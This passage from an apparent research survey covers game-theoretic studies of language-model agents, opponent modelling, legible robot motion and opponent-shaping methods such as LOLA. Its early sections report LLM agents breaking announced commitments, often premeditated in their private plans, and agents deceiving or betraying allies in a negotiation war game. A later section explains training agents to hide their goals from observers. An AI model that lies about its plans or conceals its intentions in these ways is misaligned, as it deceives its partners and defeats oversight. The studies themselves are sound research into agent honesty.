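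The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's detailed results, is the share of those broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners splitting a bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
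| Crowded bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Common pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Joint project | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude's rate of dishonesty ranged from 0% in the joint project to 61.9% in the volunteering game, and Llama's from 10.2% at the lake to 98.6% at the bar. Honesty was easy in the joint project because an agent that plans a low effort gains nothing by getting the others to work harder. All five Claude agents chose the highest effort in every round of that game and earned the maximum of 5 points each.

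Across all the games and models, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated, meaning that the agent's private plan already named a different action. The rate was above 90% in the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often. *When Agents Lie* calls this self-reported premeditation because the plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the final choice. The prompts could also raise the rate. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will announce, which may suggest that the answers can differ. The agent also sees its plan again just before it acts, so it may follow what it reads.

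GPT-5.2 agents behaved differently in the volunteering game. They mostly announced what they planned, then changed their minds after hearing the others. As with the two cars at the crossroads, a response that suits one agent fails if every agent makes it. Claude and Llama agents also struggled to choose a volunteer. In the first round, none of their groups had one, so every agent received the worst possible payoff of −5.

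### Broken words, good dinners

The diners' game shows why a mismatch rate is a poor guide to how well a group does. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. The five diners split the bill equally, so a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in value and pays only 1.2 more, gaining 3.8. The next table gives one diner's payoff in the two simplest cases.

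| The other four order | Cheap dish | Expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| All expensive | −1.8 | 2.0 |

The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which all five earn 2 if they order expensive and 3 if they order cheap.

GPT-5.2 agents broke their word 97% of the time, usually by announcing "cheap" and ordering expensive, and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke their word 98% of the time, usually by announcing "expensive" and ordering cheap, and earned 2.99.

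*When Agents Lie* does not explain why Llama agents announced the worse behaviour and then cooperated. They had nothing obvious to gain by doing so, and they rated their trust in each other at only 1.07 out of 5, even though they shared the best dinners of any group. But they were easy to predict. In a game with two actions, an agent that always does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as one that always keeps its word. Other agents could also have predicted the cheap order from earlier rounds alone.

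Agents can likewise be honest while defecting on each other. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. They ordered the expensive option almost every time and earned 2.00 throughout, so they had mainly learned to announce their defection truthfully.

*When Agents Lie* reports the same pattern in groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2. Both models began by announcing "cheap" and ordering expensive, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing "expensive". Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while payoffs stayed at 2.00. This account cannot hold for every mixed group. When one Claude agent spoke first in a group with four GPT agents, the GPT agents broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds, which would be impossible if they had all been honest from the fourth round on. Payoffs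 stayed at or very near 2.00 whether or not the agents became honest.

### One Llama among four Claudes

Llama agents did well when grouped together but badly when grouped with other models. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62 each.

If the Claude agents always ordered expensive, the Llama agent got −1.8 when it ordered cheap and 2.0 when it ordered expensive, so its average of 0.02 means that it ordered cheap about 52% of the time. Each cheap order lowered its own payoff by 3.8 and raised each of the others' by 1.2, which also accounts for the Claude agents' 2.62. The Llama agent could have guaranteed itself at least 2.00 by always ordering expensive.

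In Shi and colleagues' view, this happens because Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and cooperates in return, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When the Llama agent spoke last, after hearing all four other announcements, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. This fits their explanation, because an agent that trusts false announcements does worse when it hears more of them.

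Other results fit less well with the idea that Llama treats announcements as binding. In all-Llama groups, the agents heard "expensive" from one another and still ordered cheap, so they were not following the announcements there. When the Llama agent spoke first among Claude agents, its orders matched their announcements 55% of the time, while their orders matched its announcement 80% of the time. If Llama were the one treating announcements as binding, the first figure should be the higher one. But a match doesn't prove that the announcement influenced the order. A simpler explanation is that Llama is more willing to order cheap whatever it hears. Changing only the announcements would help to distinguish the two explanations.

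The exploitation also depended on the mix of agents in the group. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents, and *When Agents Lie* does not explain the reversal. A gap in payoffs need not mean exploitation. At the bar, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned up to 8.55 per round while the Llama agents earned almost nothing, but the Claude agent took a place that they had left empty. Groups made up only of Llama agents also earned almost nothing, because they announced that they would go and then stayed at home.

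Llama's results in groups made up of its own copies did not indicate that it would lose so much in a group with Claude, so testing each model only with copies of itself is not enough for someone building a system from several companies' models.

### Does talk steady small models?

Lorè and colleagues studied what happens when agents can talk to each other. Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four two-player games for ten rounds each. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; the stag hunt; snowdrift, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player; and harmony, in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. The researchers presented each game in six settings, such as a business deal or a team project. They ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without for each combination of model, game and setting, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

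In the pairs with messages, both agents sent one sentence before each round. Switching between actions fell from 64% to 19%. Average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, depending on the game. Agents also settled more often on the action that is best for both when both choose it.

This measure does not show whether agents did what they announced. An agent that announced "expensive" and ordered cheap ten times in a row would look perfectly steady. The switching rate without messages was also strangely high, with 91.5% of Qwen agents changing their action after every round, even in harmony, where one action was always better. Granite agents behaved similarly. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last output could produce this pattern. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only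 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

After correction for multiple comparisons, messages made play steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. They made it less steady in five, all with Gemma or Falcon in social or team settings.

#### Message or mere text

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever the extra words mean. To check for this, the researchers replayed recorded games and replaced only the latest message. The history stayed the same, and they read off the probability that the model would choose each action. If an agent chooses action A with probability p in one round and p′ in the next, its chance of switching is

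$$p(1-p') + (1-p)p' = (p'-p)^2 + p(1-p) + p'(1-p').$$

The squared term measures how far the agent's preference moved between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each round. With p = 0.6 and p′ = 0.9, the chance of switching is 0.42, of which 0.09 comes from movement and 0.33 from indecision.

The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text lowered the expected switching rate, compared with no message. A negative number means the text made switching more likely.

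| Text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The partner's message affected Qwen more than unrelated text did, so its content mattered. Unrelated text mostly reduced Qwen's indecision, while the real message also made its preference shift less between rounds. In Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as the real message. In Gemma and Granite, the latest message had almost no effect compared with silence, although nonsense attributed to the partner made both less steady. Granite's large improvement over full games therefore probably came from earlier messages, from the agent's own announcements, or from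 the different histories they created.

Even Qwen may not have benefited from learning its partner's plan. It did just as well when the prompt attributed its own words to the partner. Both players were copies of the same model and probably wrote similar messages, but the result suggests that any sensible talk about the game may make play steadier.

The effect of a message on the agents also depends on what its sender has just done. In a further test, the researchers inserted a standard message about either mutual benefit or self-interest. Gemma's expected switching rate was 12 points higher with the self-interested message than with the cooperative one if the partner had just cooperated, but 24 points lower if the partner had just defected. Granite showed a similar reversal.

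### Deals in a longer contest

A ten-round game with one decision per round gives players few chances to form alliances. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a war game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players compete for territory, each with a secret objective of controlling two regions, and they can see only the territories they hold or border. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack, share information and send each other troops. The rules don't enforce these deals, and every alliance is temporary because only one player can win.

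In 82 games, a person played against three language-model agents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions using only agents, drawn from a pool of six models. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and agents from the pool kept 70.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. The paper's summary describes people as less reliable partners than language-model agents, but the evidence clearly supports this only for Gemini.

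Agents could keep their agreements and still mislead their partners, including about why they made them. The researchers judged from the agents' written reasoning that the pool's agents sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini did so in 31.2%. In one game, an agent hid from its ally that their objectives conflicted, used the ally's support for much of the game, and then turned on it to win.

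People also promised to send support less often than the pool's agents, 0.06 times per deal compared with 0.38, so they took on fewer burdensome obligations. They won 41.5% of their games, while the pool's agents won 22.0% from the same positions. Gemini won 44.6%, so a generous agent could still play well.

Negotiating helped the agents overall. In a larger set of games, the pool's agents won 22.2% of the time when they could negotiate and 12.3% when O'Neill and colleagues barred them from it. They won 32.7% when a prompt told them to deceive where necessary. Only one player in each game received that prompt, so the result does not show how the four would fare if all of them deceived.

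### What accounts for the differences

How often agents break their announcements depends more on the game than on the model. *When Agents Lie* reports that the share of announcements each model broke varied by at least 62 percentage points across the six games. The models' averages were only 31 points apart, at 33% for Claude, 48% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for Llama. Farrell and Rabin's test of whether an announcement is self-committing explains part of the variation between games. A diner who announces "cheap" has no reason to follow through, and GPT and Claude agents broke at least 90% of their first-round announcements in the diner game. A worker who announces high effort does best by supplying it if the others will match it, and broken announcements were much rarer in the joint-project game. Llama is the exception, because it broke announcements it would have gained by keeping.

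Letting models write their own announcements did not make them more honest at first. The average mismatch rate across the games and models in *When Agents Lie* was about 70% in the first round, compared with 56.6% for the assigned announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. The studies used different models and procedures, so the gap means little. Still, the high first-round rate supports the researchers' guess that models would also break promises they wrote themselves.

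Repetition helped more, and by the tenth round the average had fallen to about 44%. But agents could become honest about very different levels of cooperation. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.2's mismatch rate fell from 97% to 5% while its payoff settled near 5, which is what everyone gets if nobody contributes. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8% while its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, about what the group would earn if each agent contributed two of its five tokens.

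The effect of model size is unclear. Qwen3-30B kept more of its assigned announcements than the much larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model kept 97% of its announcements in the three-player joint project, although a different level of effort would have earned it a higher payoff in most cases. Its apparent honesty may reflect a weaker ability to spot profitable deviations.

Instructions probably matter too. In both studies, Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payoff and said nothing about keeping their word. Agents given different instructions might behave very differently. *When Agents Lie* suggests testing whether explicit rules about what an announcement means would remove the conflict between models.

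The war game's agents kept about 70% of their agreements, far more than the one-shot results would suggest. They chose their own deals, met the same partners again, and could lose an ally by breaking a promise. Some promises were also easy to keep, such as a promise not to attack, which a player honours by doing nothing. A diner who keeps a promise to order a cheap meal gives up 3.8 points.

### Reputation and contracts

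CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation between language-model agents in social dilemmas. *When Agents Lie* reports that, in CoopEval, cooperation based on repeated interaction deteriorates when an agent's partners vary. This is a problem for agents that deal with many strangers, because a new partner will not know about an agent's broken promises unless it can see a record of them. CoopEval measures whether agents cooperate, not whether they keep announced commitments.

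The trust scores in *When Agents Lie* worked as a simple form of reputation within each group. They generally rose when agents became more honest and stayed low when agents did not. But honest defectors in the mixed groups earned high scores, while Llama agents that cooperated almost every time earned low ones. A reputation meant to support cooperation would have to record what agents ordered as well as whether their orders matched their announcements. Punishing an agent with a bad record in a group of five also hurts the other cooperators, because a diner who retaliates by ordering the expensive meal raises their bills too.

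A contract could make the announcement a commitment by fining agents who break it. None of the four studies offered agents such a contract, but the diners' payoffs can be used to work out what it would need. A fine above 3.8 would remove the gain from announcing "cheap" and ordering expensive. That alone would only make the diners honest, since they could all announce "expensive", order expensive and earn 2 each without being fined. The contract would also need a condition, such as binding the diners to order cheap only if all five sign. Each diner would then have a reason to sign, because each would earn 3 if all five signed, but only 2 if anyone refused and everyone was free to order expensive.

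## How can an agent read, or hide, a plan that is not announced?

The Llama agents' past orders would have predicted their next ones, despite the false announcements. An agent can use past actions in this way even when there are no messages. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods for doing this. It defines a model as a function that takes part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action or its goal. The term "opponent modelling" comes from early work on competitive games such as chess.

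### Four ways to model another agent

The simplest method is to count the other agent's past actions. If robot one took aisle A on 80 of its last 100 trips, robot two gives A an 80% probability and takes B. Game theorists call this method fictitious play, which dates from 1951. It is a basic form of policy reconstruction, in which an agent fits a model of another agent's policy to the actions it has observed.

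Counting how often robot one takes each aisle misses patterns. If robot one alternates between the aisles, the counts come out 50/50, even though its last trip predicts its next one exactly. Robot two can keep separate counts for each recent history, but the number of histories grows quickly with their length. With two robots and two aisles, each trip has four possible outcomes, so the last five trips have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories, and robot two needs data on each. A more compact approach is to model the other agent as a machine with a few internal states. Tit-for-tat needs only two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, however long the game lasts. Robot two can also assume that the other agent is maximising some reward and estimate that reward, which lets it predict behaviour in situations that have not come up before.

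An agent using type-based reasoning starts with a list of complete policies, called types, and infers which one best explains the observed actions. This takes far fewer observations than policy reconstruction if the list contains the right type or a similar one.

Plan recognition infers an agent's goal from its actions. Some systems compare the observed actions with a library of known plans. Others use a planner to check, for each possible goal, whether the actions so far would be an efficient way to reach it. Knowing the goal helps the observer plan far ahead, but often isn't enough to predict the observed agent's next step. Most of these methods assume that the observed agent does not know that anyone is watching.

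An agent using recursive reasoning predicts another agent's action by simulating what the other believes, including what it believes about the first agent. In the rival robots' game, a robot alone in A earns 2 and a robot alone in B earns 1. A robot that expects its rival to toss a coin should take A, which earns 1 on average, compared with ½ for B. A robot that expects its rival to reason this way should take B, and one that reasons a step further should take A. Each robot assumes it thinks one step deeper than its rival, but if both stop at the same step, they will meet. Albrecht and Stone report an estimate, fitted to a large set of human games, that people reason about 1.5 steps deep on average. In experiments with artificial agents, reasoning beyond two steps brought no significant benefit.

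Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learning agent can use such predictions. They extend Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the long-run value Q of each action. Their agent estimates a value for every combination of its own action a and its opponent's action b in a state s. It then chooses the action with the best average value over its predictions p:

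$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_b p(b \mid s)\, Q(s,a,b).$$

The predictions can come from counting, from a list of types or from recursive reasoning. (The version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's parameters also relies on policy reconstruction, but uses the result to predict how the opponent will learn.)

Choosing the best reply to a prediction is risky if the prediction might be wrong. Suppose an agent that wins matching pennies when the coins match thinks its opponent shows heads 60% of the time. If it always shows heads, it earns an average of 0.2 per round when the prediction is right, but loses 1 per round if the opponent notices and switches to tails. If it shows heads only 60% of the time, it earns just 0.04 when the prediction is right and loses at most 0.2. Several methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey have a setting that controls this trade-off between gain and risk.

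### A type inference by hand

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that sees its move before replying. The partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator, which answers cooperation with cooperation 95% of the time, or a defector, which does so 5% of the time. The agent cooperates, and so does its partner. Bayes' rule weights each type by how likely it was to give that reply:

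$$P(\text{reciprocator} \mid \text{one cooperative reply}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

A second cooperative reply raises the probability to 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.05²), or 99.7%. Each cooperative reply multiplies the odds that the opponent is a reciprocator by 19, and each defection divides them by 19, so one reply of each kind leaves the odds unchanged.

The agent had to risk cooperating to learn this. If both types always answer defection with defection, a defecting agent learns nothing about its partner. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting yields a guaranteed −2. Cooperating yields −1 if the partner cooperates and −3 if it does not, so at even odds the agent is as likely to gain a point by cooperating as to lose one.

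The agent loses more by running the test when reciprocators are rare. If only one partner in five is a reciprocator, the agent has a 23% chance of a cooperative reply. Cooperating then averages −2.54, which is 0.54 worse than defecting. But a cooperative reply would raise the probability that the partner is a reciprocator from 20% to 83%, and further cooperation would then average −1.41 per round instead of −2. Even with a 77% chance of no such reply, the agent would on average make up the initial loss over four further rounds. An agent that considers only the current round would never run the test, so it would never find the reciprocators.

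Agents can look ahead to calculate the value of the information they would gain by testing another agent, but Albrecht and Stone point out that this computation grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. A test can also change how the other agent behaves. For example, an agent that defects once to find out whether its partner tolerates defection may find that the partner never cooperates with it again.

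### When the opponent is learning too

Old observations become misleading when the other agent learns. Suppose the partner reciprocates for ten rounds and then learns that defecting scores more points. Each of its ten cooperative replies multiplied the odds that it is a reciprocator by 19, so it takes ten defections to bring those odds back to even. An agent that trusts its calculation keeps cooperating during those ten rounds and scores ten points less than it would have by defecting.

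Giving more weight to recent observations shortens this delay but makes the agent more likely to overreact to a single mistake by a partner that has not changed. The agent could also include types that learn in its list, if it knows how they learn.

Bayes' rule also only compares the types on the list, so the probability of one type can approach 100% even if none of them is right. Albrecht and Stone therefore describe a separate check of whether the agent's favoured model could plausibly have produced the recent actions. A true reciprocator would defect three times in a row against a cooperator only once in 8,000 cases. After three defections, the agent could reject the model and fall back on a safe policy, seven rounds before its odds became even. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour as an open problem, since nothing limits what a learning agent may do next.

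### Using one's own policy as the model

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built Self Other-Modeling, an early neural method for inferring another player's goal. The agent works out which goal would have led it to act as the other player just did.

The agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. At each step of a game, the agent does the following:

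1. It chooses an action, using its current guess.
2. It observes the other player's action.
3. It runs the same network from the other player's position. The guess now goes into the slot for the player's own goal, and the agent's real goal goes into the slot for the other player's.
4. It adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to make the observed action more probable. The network's weights stay fixed.

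If z_self is the agent's goal and z̃ its guess, the fourth step searches for the guess that maximises

$$\log \pi\big(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z,\, z_{\text{self}};\, \theta_{\text{self}}\big).$$

The weights θ change only at the end of each game, through ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs no extra parameters for the other player, but it assumes that the other player would pursue a goal the same way the agent would. The third step also assumes that the other player already knows the agent's goal, which is unlikely early in a game.

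Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three small grid games where each player could see everything except the other's goal. They compared it with an agent that ignored the other player's goal and with two that learned to predict the other player's next action. A fourth agent received the other player's true goal, so its performance shows how well an agent could do if the other player announced its goal truthfully.

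In the coin game, two partners share a grid with four coins in each of three colours, and each partner has one colour as its goal. Both receive the same reward, which rises with the square of the number of coins they collect in each goal colour and falls with the square of the number they collect in the third colour. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents that predicted their partner's actions were right about half the time, with five actions to choose from, but collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. They could often predict their partner's next step but had not learned to use what it revealed about the partner's goal.

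In the recipe game, two rivals need overlapping ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against each of the three weaker agents, which won about 15–20%. But it lost by a large margin to the agent that knew its goal, so a truthful announcement would have helped the receiver and hurt the sender.

In the door game, one player must stand on the right switch to hold a door open while its partner walks through to a goal. Self Other-Modeling did only slightly better here than the agents that predicted actions. It took longer to infer the goal in this game, and a correct guess is of little use if it comes late. Across the three games, the Self Other-Modeling agent settled on the right goal before the end in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct guesses came within the first five steps.

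The method takes longer to train than the alternatives because the agent must backpropagate through its network at every step. Raileanu and colleagues left three cases to future work: unfamiliar partners, changing strategies and players with different abilities. Each would weaken the assumption that the other player resembles the agent.

An agent can also adapt to others without explicitly modelling them. A network with memory that trains against many kinds of partner can learn to identify each kind from the history of the current game, with no further change to its weights. This in-context inference can also lead agents to cooperate. Explicit models are easier to inspect, though, and other planning methods can reuse them.

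Language-model agents can write their models of other players in words or scores, such as the trust ratings in *When Agents Lie*. These ratings tracked honesty fairly well but stayed low among the Llama diners, who nearly always cooperated. As in the coin game, the agents had modelled a real property of the other players, but it was a poor guide to what they needed to know.

### Making a goal obvious early

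An agent can make its goal easier to infer by changing how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. When a robot arm reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects, it moves as expected, but for much of the movement the observer cannot tell which object it will take.

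Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone who expects efficient movement. She judges each goal by how much of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, and C is the cost of a path, a simplified version of their formula is

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,C(S \to Q) + C^*(Q \to G) - C^*(S \to G)\,]\big),$$

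where C* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The expression in square brackets is the detour.

Suppose two crates stand 2 metres apart against a wall. Robot one starts 4 metres from the wall, facing the midpoint between the crates, and wants the right-hand one. If cost is distance in metres and the crates are equally likely goals at first, the formula gives these results when the robot is halfway to the wall.

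| Robot's position halfway | Total path | Probability of the right-hand crate |
|---|---|---|
| On the straight line to the crate | 4.12 m | 61% |
| Directly in front of the crate | 4.24 m | 70% |
| One metre further to the right | 5.06 m | 80% |

The first 9 percentage points of confidence cost the robot 3% more distance, while the next 10 bring the total to 23% more. To compare whole paths, researchers average the probability of the true goal over the movement and give early moments more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the score as

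$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt},$$

where ξ is the path, G* the true goal, T the duration and f(t) a weight that is larger near the start.

A planner that maximises this score alone will exaggerate too much. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes the same problem in earlier work on step-by-step planning, where an agent could keep raising its legibility by choosing a less efficient plan. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) set a limit on how far a path could stray from the expected one and tested paths on both sides of the limit with novice users. Legibility increased within the limit, but beyond it users found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew the goal. The formula includes only the listed goals, but a person who sees a robot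 swing far to the right may suspect that it is going somewhere else.

Moderate exaggeration seems worthwhile when people and robots work together. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task shared by a person and a robot, and the results suggested better performance, smoother collaboration and more trust. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more comfortable. These observers already expected efficient movement, whereas a learning agent would need training to develop that expectation or some other way of reading the robot's path.

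### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* does without a model of the observer. One agent, Alice, knows which of several goals carries the reward. A second agent, Bob, must infer this by watching her. Alice trains alone, knowing only whether Bob will be a friend or a rival, and maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A;G \mid S).$$

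The first term is her expected reward. The second is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G in a given state S, which measures how much her action reveals about the goal. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. The size of β sets how much expected reward she will give up to do so.

To calculate the information, compare π_g, Alice's policy when her goal is g, with π₀, her average policy over all goals:

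$$I(A;G \mid S) = \sum_g p(g) \sum_s p(s \mid g) \sum_a \pi_g(a \mid s) \log_2 \frac{\pi_g(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose Alice has one of two equally likely goals. In a state where she always goes left for one and right for the other, her action reveals one bit, which is enough to identify her goal. If she goes up for both, it reveals nothing. If she goes left 75% of the time for one goal and 25% for the other, and otherwise right, it reveals about 0.19 bits. She cannot reliably reach her goal without revealing some information along the way, because at some point her route must depend on where she is going.

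The paper also tests a version based on I(S;G), the information that Alice's position reveals about her goal. This version suits observers who can see where she is but not which action she chose, although Alice must count how often she visits each position under each goal.

#### Hiding for free

In the first experiment, the goals are the top corners of a 5 × 5 grid. Alice earns 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one. She learned to move sideways at once when β was 0.025, and to go up as far as she could before turning when β was −0.025. From the middle of the bottom row, both routes take six moves, but the first reveals the goal on move one and the second on move five. Neither route reduces her reward, because there are several shortest routes and the extra term only affects which of them she takes.

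The researchers then fixed Alice's policy and trained Bob to find the goal by watching her. They trained five Alices for each setting and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it, and Alice reached it before him more often, by a similar margin. Results for Alices trained without the extra term fell in between, closer to those for Alices that revealed the goal. Bob's results hardly varied between runs when Alice revealed her goal, but varied much more when she hid it.

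#### Hiding at a price

In the second experiment, Alice has to take a longer route to hide her goal. She needs a key to open the right one of two doors. Each door has its own key near her starting point, and a master key that opens both is on the longer route. She can pick up only one key, so choosing a door's own key reveals her goal. Bob starts closer to the doors and will win the race if he learns the goal early.

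Without the extra term, or with β at 0.25, Alice took the shortest route and never touched the master key, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β at −0.25, Alice learned to take the master key in about half the training runs, and Bob beat or tied the Alices that did much less than half the time. The detour reduced their reward in solo training, because later rewards count for less. If the discount factor were 0.9, a two-step detour would reduce the value of the reward by 19%. The detour benefits Alice only when a rival is watching, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often she will have one.

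Revealing the goal did not require a longer route in either experiment, since the shortest route already revealed it or Alice could choose a shortest route that did. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot had to take a longer path to reveal its goal because its straight route was ambiguous.

#### What the observer already knows

Mutual information measures what a well-informed observer could learn, which may differ from what a particular observer learns. If Alice always stepped right before going to the left-hand goal, and left before going to the right-hand one, her first step would carry a full bit of information about her goal. A Bob that had trained with her would read the step correctly, but a newcomer who expected efficient movement would go to the wrong corner. A positive β therefore does not guarantee that strangers will understand her. In these games, wasted steps lowered the reward, which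 discouraged such codes, and each Bob had a long time to learn his Alice's habits.

Hiding a goal is more robust than feinting to what the observer knows. If Alice goes up whichever goal she has, Bob gains nothing by learning her policy. A feint works only until he has seen it often enough to expect it.

Alice must also know in advance whether her observer is a friend. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers planning for several observers at once, including motion that obscures the goal. If a partner and a rival see the same movements and know the same things about Alice, any step that informs one also informs the other. She can inform her partner without informing the rival only if the two differ in what they see or know, such as when a corner blocks the rival's view or only her partner has learned to read one of her habits.

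## How does an agent take account of how its opponent will learn?

If robot two knows how robot one learns, it can predict where robot one will drive after its next round of learning and plan for that, which is called policy prediction. It can also shape robot one's learning, as it did when it kept driving through aisle A until robot one moved to B. The two methods need almost the same calculation but can lead to opposite behaviour.

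### Replying to the opponent's next policy

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, added a forecast to the naive learner's update. The agent first works out the opponent's next naive step,

$$\hat\theta^2 = \theta^2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

and then improves its own return against the forecast policy instead of the current one:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\hat\theta^2).$$

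The number η sets how far ahead the agent looks, and δ is its own step size as before.

Zhang and Lesser proved that with this small change, both players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each, provided η is small enough. This holds even when only one player uses policy prediction and the other is naive. Two naive learners have no such guarantee. In a zero-sum game their average payoffs converge, but their policies may keep circling the equilibrium. If η is too large, the forecast can mislead the agent, and the players may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

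To forecast the opponent's policy, the agent must know the current policy and the direction in which it is changing. Zhang and Lesser also built a practical version for agents that observe only their own rewards. But the agent treats the forecast as given and does not consider how its own policy might change what the opponent learns.

### Deriving the LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues made the opponent's learning step part of what the agent optimises. A LOLA agent tries to maximise

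$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2\big), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

which is its return after the opponent has taken one naive step. The step Δθ² depends on θ¹, because the opponent learns from games against agent 1. Agent 1 can therefore ask which change in θ¹ would produce the most useful step.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation to this return. It starts from the current value and adds the size of the opponent's step times the slope in that direction:

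$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The next step is to differentiate with respect to θ¹. The added term is a product, and both of its factors depend on θ¹, so the product rule gives two corrections to the naive slope:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \underbrace{(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{anticipate}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{shape}}.$$

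The labels "anticipate" and "shape" come from Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. The "anticipate" correction accounts for the opponent having moved. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that this correction alone turns naive learning into policy prediction, and they call the resulting method LookAhead. The "shape" correction accounts for agent 1's influence on where the opponent moves.

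Foerster and colleagues kept only the "shape" correction. In their terms, they dropped the dependency of ∇_{θ²}V¹ on θ¹, because they wanted to focus on shaping, and they left the effect of restoring it to future work. The LOLA update is then

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

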